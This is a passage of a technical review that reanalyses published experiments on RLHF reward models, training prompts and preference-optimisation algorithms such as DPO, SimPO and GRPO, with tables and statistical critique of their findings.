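The next table shows the main effects and interactions calculated from these results. A positive main effect favors the larger reward model, the data mixture or the mixed prompts.

| Effect | GSM8K | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model size | +2.25 | +0.15 | +0.4 |
| Reward-model data | −4.25 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
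| Prompts | 0.0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Size × data | −1.25 | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| Size × prompts | −0.5 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Data × prompts | 0.0 | −1.35 | −0.2 |
| Size × data × prompts | +1.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract credits larger reward models with a 5-point gain in mathematics. That gain is the change from 53.0 to 58.0 when UltraFeedback supplied both the data and the prompts. The other three comparisons of reward model size show gains of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 points, so the average across all four is 2.25 points, less than half the published maximum.

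Changing the reward model's data has a larger effect than changing the model's size in all three columns, and the larger dataset gives worse results. The mixture lowers the GSM8K score even though it includes PRM800k, a mathematics dataset. But PRM800k makes up less than 3 percent of the mixture, while StackExchange and HH-RLHF together make up almost half.

The effect of the prompts on coding scores depends on the reward model's training data. Mixed prompts raise the score by an average of 0.6 points with reward models trained on UltraFeedback and lower it by 2.1 with those trained on the mixture. The drop is odd because the mixture should have prepared the reward models better for coding questions. The StackExchange data may be the reason. Training on it directly with DPO also lowered coding scores, and adding coding prompts would give a reward model more chances to reward the kinds of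 answers that StackExchange voters prefer.

Each model was trained only once, so some of the effects may be noise. With the 200 questions that the GSM8K test probably used, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A main effect compares two averages of four scores, so its standard error would be about 2.5 points if the scores were independent. By that estimate, the size effect could easily be due to chance. But the eight models started from the same weights and answered the same questions, so some of the random error cancels out in the comparison.

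Another way to estimate the noise is to treat the interactions as pure noise and measure their size. On GSM8K, their root mean square is 0.8 points. By that measure, the data effect of −4.25 is very unlikely to be chance, while the size effect of +2.25 is borderline. The estimate rests on only four numbers, but the overall averages also suggest that the differences aren't all random. In all 12 comparisons that change a single component, the overall average moves in the same direction as the main effect.

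### A second change in the larger reward models' runs

The measured effect of reward model size also reflects a change in the KL penalty coefficient. Ivison and colleagues set it to 0.0325 for the 70-billion-parameter reward models and 0.05 for the smaller ones, because they found that only the larger ones benefited from a weaker penalty. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing between two tuned recipes, but it can't isolate the effect of size, because a weaker penalty itself tends to raise AlpacaEval 2 scores and lower GSM8K scores.

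*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best Arena-Hard score, even after a correction for style. The resulting policy also scored about 3 percent higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than one trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On coding benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1 percent. The policy trained with the small reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. In both studies, the reward model's size would look important on a mathematics test but not on a coding test.

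### Four reward models, three winners

Ivison and colleagues also tested the four reward models without training a policy. They used RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better answer in each pair higher, and best-of-N. In best-of-N, the SFT model generated 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table compares these results with those of PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

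| Measure | 13B, UltraFeedback | 13B, mixture | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 61.0 | **79.8** | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Best-of-16, GSM8K | 60.5 | 60.5 | 67.0 | **67.5** |
| Best-of-16, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.5 | 22.3 | **22.4** | 19.0 |
| Best-of-16, average | 56.9 | 58.3 | **61.1** | 60.6 |
| PPO, GSM8K | 53.0 | 51.0 | **58.0** | 51.5 |
| PPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 26.7 | **31.6** |
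| PPO, overall average | 62.2 | 61.6 | **62.8** | 61.8 |

A developer who chose a reward model by its RewardBench score would pick the small mixture model, which produced the worst of the four policies on GSM8K, on AlpacaEval 2 and overall. A developer who cared about AlpacaEval 2 would pick the large mixture model, and one who cared about arithmetic or the overall average would pick the large UltraFeedback model.

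How much a larger reward model helps depends on both the benchmark and the data. With UltraFeedback, the larger model adds 5.0 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2. With the mixture, it adds 0.5 points on GSM8K and 5.9 on AlpacaEval 2. The effect of size could therefore look large or negligible in a study that used only one dataset and one benchmark.

RewardBench's breakdown by subject helps explain why it led to the wrong choice of model. The small UltraFeedback reward model got 52.2 percent of the safety pairs right, barely better than chance. Training on the mixture raised this to 85.9 percent, which accounts for 7.5 points of the small mixture model's 18.8-point lead over the UltraFeedback one on RewardBench. But the policy had little to gain from a reward model that was more accurate on safety. The SFT model already scored 91.8 on safety, and it still scored 91.8 after PPO with the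 small UltraFeedback reward model.

The large mixture model is more puzzling. It was the best of the four at picking correct GSM8K answers from 16 candidates, but its policy scored only 51.5. On AlpacaEval 2 the reverse happened, with the lowest score in best-of-16 and the highest after PPO. One possible reason is that best-of-N can't move far from the original model. Its KL divergence is approximately

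$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 answers. The reward model only ever scores answers that the SFT model would plausibly write. PPO has no such ceiling and can reach answers on which the reward model is less reliable. It also trains on UltraFeedback's prompts, so a reward model that recognizes correct arithmetic may get few chances to teach it.

### Prompts aimed at one test

The mixed prompts had no average effect on GSM8K, but the extra mathematics prompts made up only about a fifth of the set. Ivison and colleagues also tried prompts aimed at GSM8K alone. They compared the questions from the benchmark's training set, without the answers, to mathematics prompts from other sources and to 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

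The GSM8K questions produced large gains with either of the 70-billion-parameter reward models. The best policy scored 62 percent, compared with 46 for the SFT model and 58 for the best of the eight models above. But the small UltraFeedback reward model produced a worse policy with either set of mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because it couldn't score unfamiliar questions well.

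Training prompts can matter a lot for a narrow test, provided they closely match it and the reward model can judge the answers. DPO has no equivalent of these prompts. The close match also makes the gain hard to interpret, because practising GSM8K-style questions may teach the policy less about mathematics in general than the score suggests. A MATH score for the model that reached 62 percent would help settle this.

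The mixed prompts hurt Llama 3's performance badly. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model after PPO with the large UltraFeedback reward model and each set of prompts. It also shows the effect of the same prompt change on Llama 2.

| Category | Llama 3, UltraFeedback prompts | Llama 3, mixed prompts | Change | Change on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60.8 | 40.6 | −20.2 | −0.8 |
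| Coding | 55.0 | 48.2 | −6.8 | +1.1 |
| Truthfulness | 72.8 | 62.4 | −10.4 | −1.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 91.0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Instruction following | 55.8 | 53.0 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Factuality | 58.5 | 58.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 58.9 | −6.9 | −0.4 |

The researchers added these prompts to improve mathematics and coding, but reasoning scores fell by 20 points and coding scores by 7. Their summary that mixed prompts were "not improving performance" understates this result. The loss in reasoning is far too large to come from the choice of test questions. It could still come from one unstable run, since some of the team's longer PPO runs also collapsed. Repeating the training would show whether the prompts caused the loss. A researcher who measured only safety and factuality would have seen almost no change.

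The origin of the reward model may have contributed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that PPO can work much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different base models. In the Llama 3 runs, the reward model came from Llama 2. This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the same reward model gave the best Llama 3 result with UltraFeedback's prompts. But a mismatched reward model might work less well on unfamiliar questions. If so, the effect of the prompts depends on the pairing of reward model and policy. The eight-model experiment couldn't detect this because all its models came from Llama 2.

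### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained model?

Four reward models are too few to measure how well a benchmark predicts the results of training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine to test their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Wen and colleagues used ten. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2, scored more than 100 reward models on it, and checked the scores against results from both best-of-N and PPO. The three studies differ in almost everything that could affect how well a benchmark appears to predict training results.

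| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Measure of success | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Nine public models | To label pairs for DPO | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | Ten, trained with different shares of wrong labels | Best-of-N | Another reward model's score | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same ten | PPO without a KL penalty | Another reward model's score | 0.61 |
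| Malik and colleagues | Public models and their own | Best-of-N and PPO | Benchmark scores | Strong for best-of-N, "a helpful signal" for PPO |

Frick and colleagues come closest to measuring what users want. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored them with every reward model. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer and a lower-ranked one became the rejected answer. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each of the nine resulting datasets and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

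The best reward model raised the Arena score from 1178 to 1216, but four of the nine lowered it slightly. Larger reward models weren't reliably better. The largest, Nemotron-4 with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, at 1172. In the InternLM2 family, the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 1204 and the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter model scored 1173, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

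Accuracy on human preferences predicted these scores better than accuracy on problems with checkable answers, which makes sense when the outcome is a human vote. Among the checkable tests, accuracy on MATH predicted them best. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

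RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. This is weak evidence that the benchmark is misleading, because the researchers deliberately chose reward models that did well on it, and a benchmark predicts less when all the candidates have similar scores. Their own correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine models, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic, since they compared many combinations of metrics and subjects before choosing the best predictors.

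Human votes are expensive, so Wen and colleagues used a reward model as the standard of quality. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each one in turn served as the true standard while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it. Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves:

$$\frac{J_{r^*}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}{J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi_0)}$$

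$J_{r^*}$ is the average true reward of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy trained with an imperfect reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained with the true reward. A value of 1 means that the reward model's errors did not lower the trained policy's average true reward.

Accuracy predicted this share fairly well for best-of-N and less well for PPO. The gap was largest in mathematics, where accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with success on the same kind of prompts for best-of-N, but only 0.15 for PPO. Accuracy on safety prompts predicted PPO's success in mathematics better, at 0.31. The corresponding PPO figure for coding was 0.53. The large mixture model in Ivison and colleagues' study fits this pattern: it was good at choosing correct arithmetic answers but not at training other models to do arithmetic.

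The design may exaggerate the link between accuracy and success because random label errors do less harm than a systematic bias that a policy can exploit, so real reward models may be harder to predict. But it may also understate the link, because a policy trained using PPO without a KL penalty can drift much further than it would in normal use.

Comparing more answers to each prompt is a simple way to improve such benchmarks. Wen and colleagues found slightly higher correlations for both best-of-N and PPO when they used five answers instead of two. RewardBench 2 uses four, one correct and three incorrect for most subjects, which lowers the expected score for guessing to 25 percent. Its prompts are mostly new questions from real users, so a reward model can't do well just by having seen the usual test questions. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

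Malik and colleagues warn that correlations from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on which downstream tasks the researchers choose. *RM-Bench* (2024), for example, reports that its scores predict the gains from best-of-N on MATH and HumanEval, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a higher correlation than other benchmarks with both best-of-N and PPO. Both claims could be true even if neither benchmark is the best choice for a general assistant. Researchers judge a reward-model benchmark by an evaluation suite, so how useful it seems depends on which suite they use, as it does for the reward models the benchmark helps developers choose.

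### Rufus-Air's prompt sets

Training prompts still cause problems in much larger models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The last of eight training stages was reinforcement learning with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The team considered prompts from three preference datasets and ignored their labels during training.

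When the team trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. This happened even though the reward model separated HelpSteer3's preferred and rejected answers by 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for a Chatbot Arena dataset and 4.2 for HH-RLHF. The researchers think that HelpSteer3's complex tasks were too hard for the reward model to score consistently. Training on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts mainly hurt coding and instruction following. The report gives no scores for these trials, so the size of the changes is unknown.

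After removing examples with empty or otherwise defective answers, the team settled on the remaining 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts. With these, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent for creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. This stage would therefore show a large improvement on a chat-preference benchmark but almost none on a mathematics benchmark.

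Chang and colleagues could have learned from RewardBench 2 that the Skywork reward model is weak at judging instruction following. Its average of 78.4 is one of the higher ones, and it scores 94.0 for safety and 96.4 for staying on topic, but only 50.0 on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter. They reached the same conclusion through training, and ruled out instruction-following prompts because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether an answer met complex constraints.

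## Algorithm rankings across tasks and model sizes

Researchers who keep the data fixed and change only the algorithm disagree about which algorithm is best. Li's study from March 2026 is the widest controlled comparison. In it, SimPO came last on GSM8K with a small model and first with a larger one. SimPO's first place depends on how the scoring program finds the answer in the text, but another reversal in the same results is more reliable.

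### From two algorithms to dozens

The early debate was about DPO and PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example of how DPO can go wrong. Suppose there are only three possible answers, the reference model never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the two answers in the pair, so a policy can minimize it by never giving the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent minimizes the loss, although nothing in the data supports the third answer. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out and leaves the first answer as the best choice. In practice, the two algorithms have scored much closer together than this example suggests. The average overall gap was 0.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

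Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, mostly versions of DPO with a different loss. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one. KTO learns from single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

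Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, $\beta$ scales the reward, and $\gamma$ is the target margin between the rewards of the preferred and rejected answers.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a simpler relative of PPO. For each prompt, the model generates a group of $N$ answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, $A_i=r_i-\frac1N\sum_j r_j$. Using the group's average as the baseline removes the need for PPO's value model. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. GRPO is online, meaning the model keeps generating new answers during training, whereas standard DPO is offline.

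### One training task, three kinds of test

Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs, all using the same code and the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The offline preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers, while SFT trained the model to imitate reference solutions. The SFT and DPO runs therefore differ in both data and algorithm. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, generated four new answers per problem.

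The table shows the results at 1.5 billion parameters. The last column averages ARC-Challenge (ARC-C), HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 59.26 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 | 59.01 |
| Range | 19.3 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

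The GSM8K range is far too large to be noise, since a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. SGRPO and SimPO, the methods at the two ends, account for most of the range. The other four are within 5.3 points of each other.

On MATH, SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO drops from first to fourth, which Li calls an inversion. But with 5,000 problems and an accuracy of about 27 percent, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Five equally good models with independent errors of that size would typically span about 1.5 points, nearly three times the observed range. (The errors here are probably not independent, because the models started from the same weights and answered the same problems.) The MATH results therefore show that the gaps between algorithms shrink, not that their ranking reverses. Li gives the rank correlation between the two tests as 0.0, which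 is the expected value for unrelated orders, while a complete inversion would give −1.

The general benchmarks don't separate the methods either. Every trained model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained model's 59.30. Li calculates that the range across methods is 36 times smaller on MATH than on GSM8K, and 41 times smaller on the general benchmarks, but these ratios mean little because the smaller ranges may be entirely noise.

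SimPO trails SFT by 15.7 points on GSM8K but by only 0.3 on MATH. If SimPO had damaged the model's mathematical ability in general, the MATH score should have fallen too, so the damage seems confined to problems like the ones used in training. This fits Li's conclusion that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on tests that resemble the training task, although an experiment with only one training task can't establish that.

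### How SimPO went from last to first

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8 on GSM8K, ahead of DPO at 83.9, IPO at 81.4, KTO at 80.2 and SFT at 76.4. Li presents this as a complete reversal caused by model size. These scores count only answers in the expected format (strict extraction), but Li also reports scores from a flexible search for the number in each response.

The table shows each method's lead over SFT under both rules. All figures come from the original runs, which were done before Li corrected an error in the random seeds.

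| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (score) | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | −3.5 | −5.8 | +7.4 | +4.7 |
| IPO | −2.3 | −3.3 | +4.9 | +2.8 |
| KTO | −3.0 | −4.4 | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| SimPO | −11.2 | −12.5 | +9.4 | +0.7 |

Under flexible extraction, DPO ranks first of the five methods at 7 billion parameters, and SimPO ranks fourth. As model size increases, SimPO goes from far behind SFT to roughly level with it, so its deficit shrinks instead of reversing. Under strict extraction, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters, but that lead is only about 1.4 standard errors.

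The comparison of DPO with SFT is more convincing. DPO trails SFT in the small model and leads in the large one under both extraction rules. The interaction between model size and algorithm, calculated as half the difference between the DPO-minus-SFT gaps in the two models, is 5.5 points with strict extraction and 5.2 with flexible. The flexible figure is about four times the standard error from the choice of questions, though variation between training runs would add to that error. One possible explanation is that the larger model already solves most of the problems in its own way and gains little from copying GSM8K's reference solutions. SFT and DPO also used different data, so the interaction may come from the data rather than the algorithm.

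SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points above its flexible score, which Li interprets as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But if a response is well formatted and ends with its answer, both rules should extract the same number. The strict rule must have marked SimPO correct on at least 64 questions that the flexible rule marked wrong. This could happen if the flexible rule takes the last number in the response, as Ivison and colleagues' scoring program does, and the model writes other numbers after giving the right answer in the right format. Reading those responses would show whether it did.

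The extraction rule matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where it determines whether training helps or hurts.

| 3-billion-parameter model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |

SFT and DPO raise the strict score by 7.4 and 5.8 points but lower the flexible score by 18.7 and 20.0 points. A developer who saw only the strict scores would conclude that the training had worked, even though the model gave the right number far less often.

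These results also weaken Li's estimate of how much model size matters. He ranks model size first, with an effect of about 50 points, and the loss function last, with about 1 point. The untrained model's strict score rises from 10.7 at 3 billion parameters to 75.8 at 7 billion. But the smaller model found the right number for 62.9 percent of questions, so the score could rise by at most 37 points under flexible extraction. The ranking also depends partly on which sizes he compared, since his largest model is 14 times the size of his smallest. In his own results at 7 billion parameters, the four preference losses span 5.6 points, compared with the effect of about 1 point he reports for the loss function.

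### Missing runs and an unusual setting

The small and large models differed in training method as well as size. Li updated all the weights of the models with up to 3 billion parameters, but used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the 7-billion-parameter model. To separate the two changes, he also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA and got nearly the same scores as with full training. He calls this a 2×2 factorial, but it lacks the fourth combination, full training at 7 billion parameters, which was too large for his hardware. Without it, the experiment can't rule out the possibility that LoRA matters only for the larger model.

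The results at 7 billion parameters also amount to a single run per method. Li discovered that his software always used the same default seed to order the training data, so offline runs that were supposed to be independent were identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO had scored exactly 51.18 with each of three seeds. After fixing this, he repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, and the order of the methods didn't change. But SimPO's score at 1.5 billion fell from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, with the three new runs ranging from 36.9 to 41.1. He reports no corrected runs at 7 billion, so the zero variation listed beside SimPO's winning score there isn't evidence that it would win again.

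SimPO's settings may have contributed to its poor results with small models. Li set $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. To reach the target margin with these settings, the average log-probability per token must be $\gamma/\beta=5$ higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. The geometric mean of the token probabilities must therefore be about $e^5\approx148$ times as high for the preferred answer. With $\beta=2.5$ and the same $\gamma$, a factor of 1.2 would be enough.

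Li says he used each variant's published default settings. But he set $\beta=0.1$ for SimPO, as he did for DPO, IPO and KTO, whereas SimPO's developers used 2 or 2.5. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, while SimPO averages them over the tokens, so the same $\beta$ has a much weaker effect in SimPO.

The low $\beta$ also removes most of the extra weight that the loss would otherwise give to pairs the model ranks incorrectly. Training weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current gap in average log-probability. As $\Delta$ goes from −1 to 1, this weight falls only from 0.65 to 0.60. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model. This can't be the full explanation, because the same settings produced a high strict score at 7 billion parameters. Rerunning SimPO with a larger $\beta$ at both sizes would show how much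 of the apparent effect of size comes from the low $\beta$.

### Twenty variants of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, five times each. On GSM8K, plain DPO averaged 49.8, the best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9, and the worst, SimPO, averaged 38.2. Li compared each of the 19 alternatives with DPO and, to account for the number of tests, required a $p$-value below $0.05/19\approx0.0026$. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO. He concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

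The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The paper claims an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, which it equates to 0.8 standard deviations. With five runs per method, the test statistic needs to exceed about 4.3 to pass the threshold. If the true difference is 0.8 standard deviations, the statistic's expected size is only around

$$0.8\times\sqrt{5/2}\approx1.3$$

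and the chance of passing is about 2 percent, not 80. Reaching 80 percent would take nearly 50 runs of each method. With five runs, the true difference would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27, so that means a difference of almost 8 points.

ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.9, without correcting for its selection as the best of 19. Even for the variant with the average closest to DPO's, the interval runs from about 3 points worse to 3.5 points better. Given these data, some variants could still be usefully better than DPO. Showing that the variants are equivalent to DPO would require a separate test with a margin chosen in advance, like the one Gringras used for scaffolds.

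The results contain evidence that the loss function matters. Without the two lowest-scoring variants, SimPO and AlphaPO, the averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those 18 were equally good, noise between runs would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1, and an analysis of variance puts the probability of a spread as large as the observed one far below one in a thousand. Some of these losses probably outperform others, though the experiment can't identify which ones beat DPO.

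Both calculations assume that the five runs were independent, which is doubtful. According to Li, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with identical losses in all five runs, apparently because of the same seed problem. Yet every variant's scores vary across its runs. If the runs produced identical models, their answers should have been identical too, because the evaluation always chose the most likely next token. The paper doesn't explain where the variation came from. In the three corrected runs, DPO's standard deviation was only 0.61. At that noise level, five runs could detect differences of about 2 points.

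Li is the study's only author, and all his models come from one family. He has released the code, settings and outputs, and estimates that the whole project cost about $705 in computing time, so other researchers could check it cheaply.

### Five studies and their winners

Four other studies help show which findings extend beyond Qwen models and GSM8K. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs at Google. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO (another version of DPO without a reference model) on 13 benchmarks. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, compared offline and online training on mathematics and chat. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO, PPO and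 REINFORCE to a 70-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than PPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline.

| Study | Starting model | Training task | Metric | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | School mathematics | GSM8K accuracy | SGRPO |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 7B | School mathematics | GSM8K accuracy | SimPO (strict), DPO (flexible) |
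| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Varied mathematics | MATH-500 accuracy | Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, about equal |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Chat | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Online DPO or GRPO, depending on test and judge |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | Summarizing Reddit posts | Win rate against SFT model | GRPO |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Win rate against SFT model | Online DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, tied |
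| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | Chat | 13 benchmarks | A different method on different tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 70B | Chat | Three LLM-judged tests | REINFORCE |

Much of the disagreement about DPO disappears when results for its online and offline versions are considered separately. Other conflicts remain, even between studies that use the same benchmark.

### Online generation and the loss function

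Li's SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, but SGRPO learned from new answers throughout training and DPO didn't. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of new answers by running DPO online as well. On mathematics problems, a program marked the model's answers, and DPO trained on a random correct answer paired with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring answer paired with the lowest.

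They also varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated answers with the latest weights. Offline DPO used the starting model's answers throughout, online DPO updated the copy after every training step, and semi-online DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. The table shows the 10-step version. GPT-4-1106, an older version of GPT-4, judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2 here, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

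| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On the mathematics tests, online DPO and GRPO score within a point of each other, while offline DPO is clearly behind both. The large gap between SGRPO and DPO in Li's study therefore probably comes mostly from generating new answers during training, not from the loss. One of his 20 variants, "Online DPO", scored 1.4 points below plain DPO, but it probably didn't generate new answers throughout training. None of the 20 took more than 27 minutes on one GPU, while SGRPO took about 84 minutes on two.

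The importance of online training depends on whether one measures its benefit in points or as a share of the total gain. Switching from offline to online DPO adds 5.0 points on MATH-500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a sixfold difference. But offline DPO achieves 44 to 56 percent of online DPO's total gain on all four tests, so the switch accounts for about half of the gain in both mathematics and chat.

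Infrequent updates work better for mathematics than for chat. With updates every 100 steps, semi-online DPO scored 58.9 on MATH-500, as good as fully online training. In the chat experiment, updating every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Updating every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 7.4 points on Arena-Hard.

Online DPO and GRPO also rank differently on the two chat tests. Online DPO leads by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, while GRPO leads by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. Both gaps are larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but they may not be larger than the variation between training runs. The choice of judge explains part of the reversal, because online DPO also leads on Arena-Hard when GPT-4-1106 is the judge.

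Li found that online training's advantage vanished on MATH, but Lanchantin and colleagues found a clear advantage on MATH-500, a selection of the same problems. The training data may explain the difference. Li used GSM8K's school-level problems, while Lanchantin and colleagues used NuminaMath, which is closer to MATH. This supports the idea that an algorithm's effect is largest on tests that resemble its training problems. The MATH-500 result also shows that MATH problems can reveal differences between algorithms.

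However, training on one task can change scores on very different tests. When the Meta researchers trained the model only on chat prompts with online DPO, its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training only on mathematics slightly raised its chat scores. With the algorithm fixed, the choice between chat and mathematics training changed the MATH-500 score by 23.7 points, while replacing online DPO with GRPO changed it by 0.6. Li found no such side effects on his general benchmarks, but he trained only on mathematics, so he couldn't have detected damage from chat training.

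### No stable order on chat tasks

Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm a similar chance to do well by trying three values for each of three settings. They then compared the best version of each with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table shows some of the win rates.

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
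| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO (online) | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of N answers | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

The paper lists IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but in dialogue IPO does no better than the SFT model. IPO beats PPO by 11 points on summaries and trails it by 8 in dialogue. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so this 19-point swing is almost three times its standard error of about 7. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline do well on both tasks, and the differences between them are small enough to be noise.

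The win rates may also make the trained models look better than they are. The researchers estimate that the judge is right 70 percent of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70 percent of comparisons, and an observed rate of 69 percent would mean that it was better on nearly all of them. That seems too good for such small models. More likely, some of the judge's errors favor the trained models, which learned from a smaller Gemma reward model that may share the judge's biases.

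Saeidi and colleagues found that the best algorithm changed from test to test, but they conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the others. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B Instruct, with SFT for comparison and the best score in bold.

| Test | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.7 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 38.3 | **38.5** |
| MMLU | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.7 | **61.7** | 60.5 |
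| TruthfulQA | 49.5 | **68.2** | 67.0 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Reasoning, seven tests | 69.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | **70.6** | 68.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.47 | 7.51 | **7.60** | 7.51 | 7.08 |

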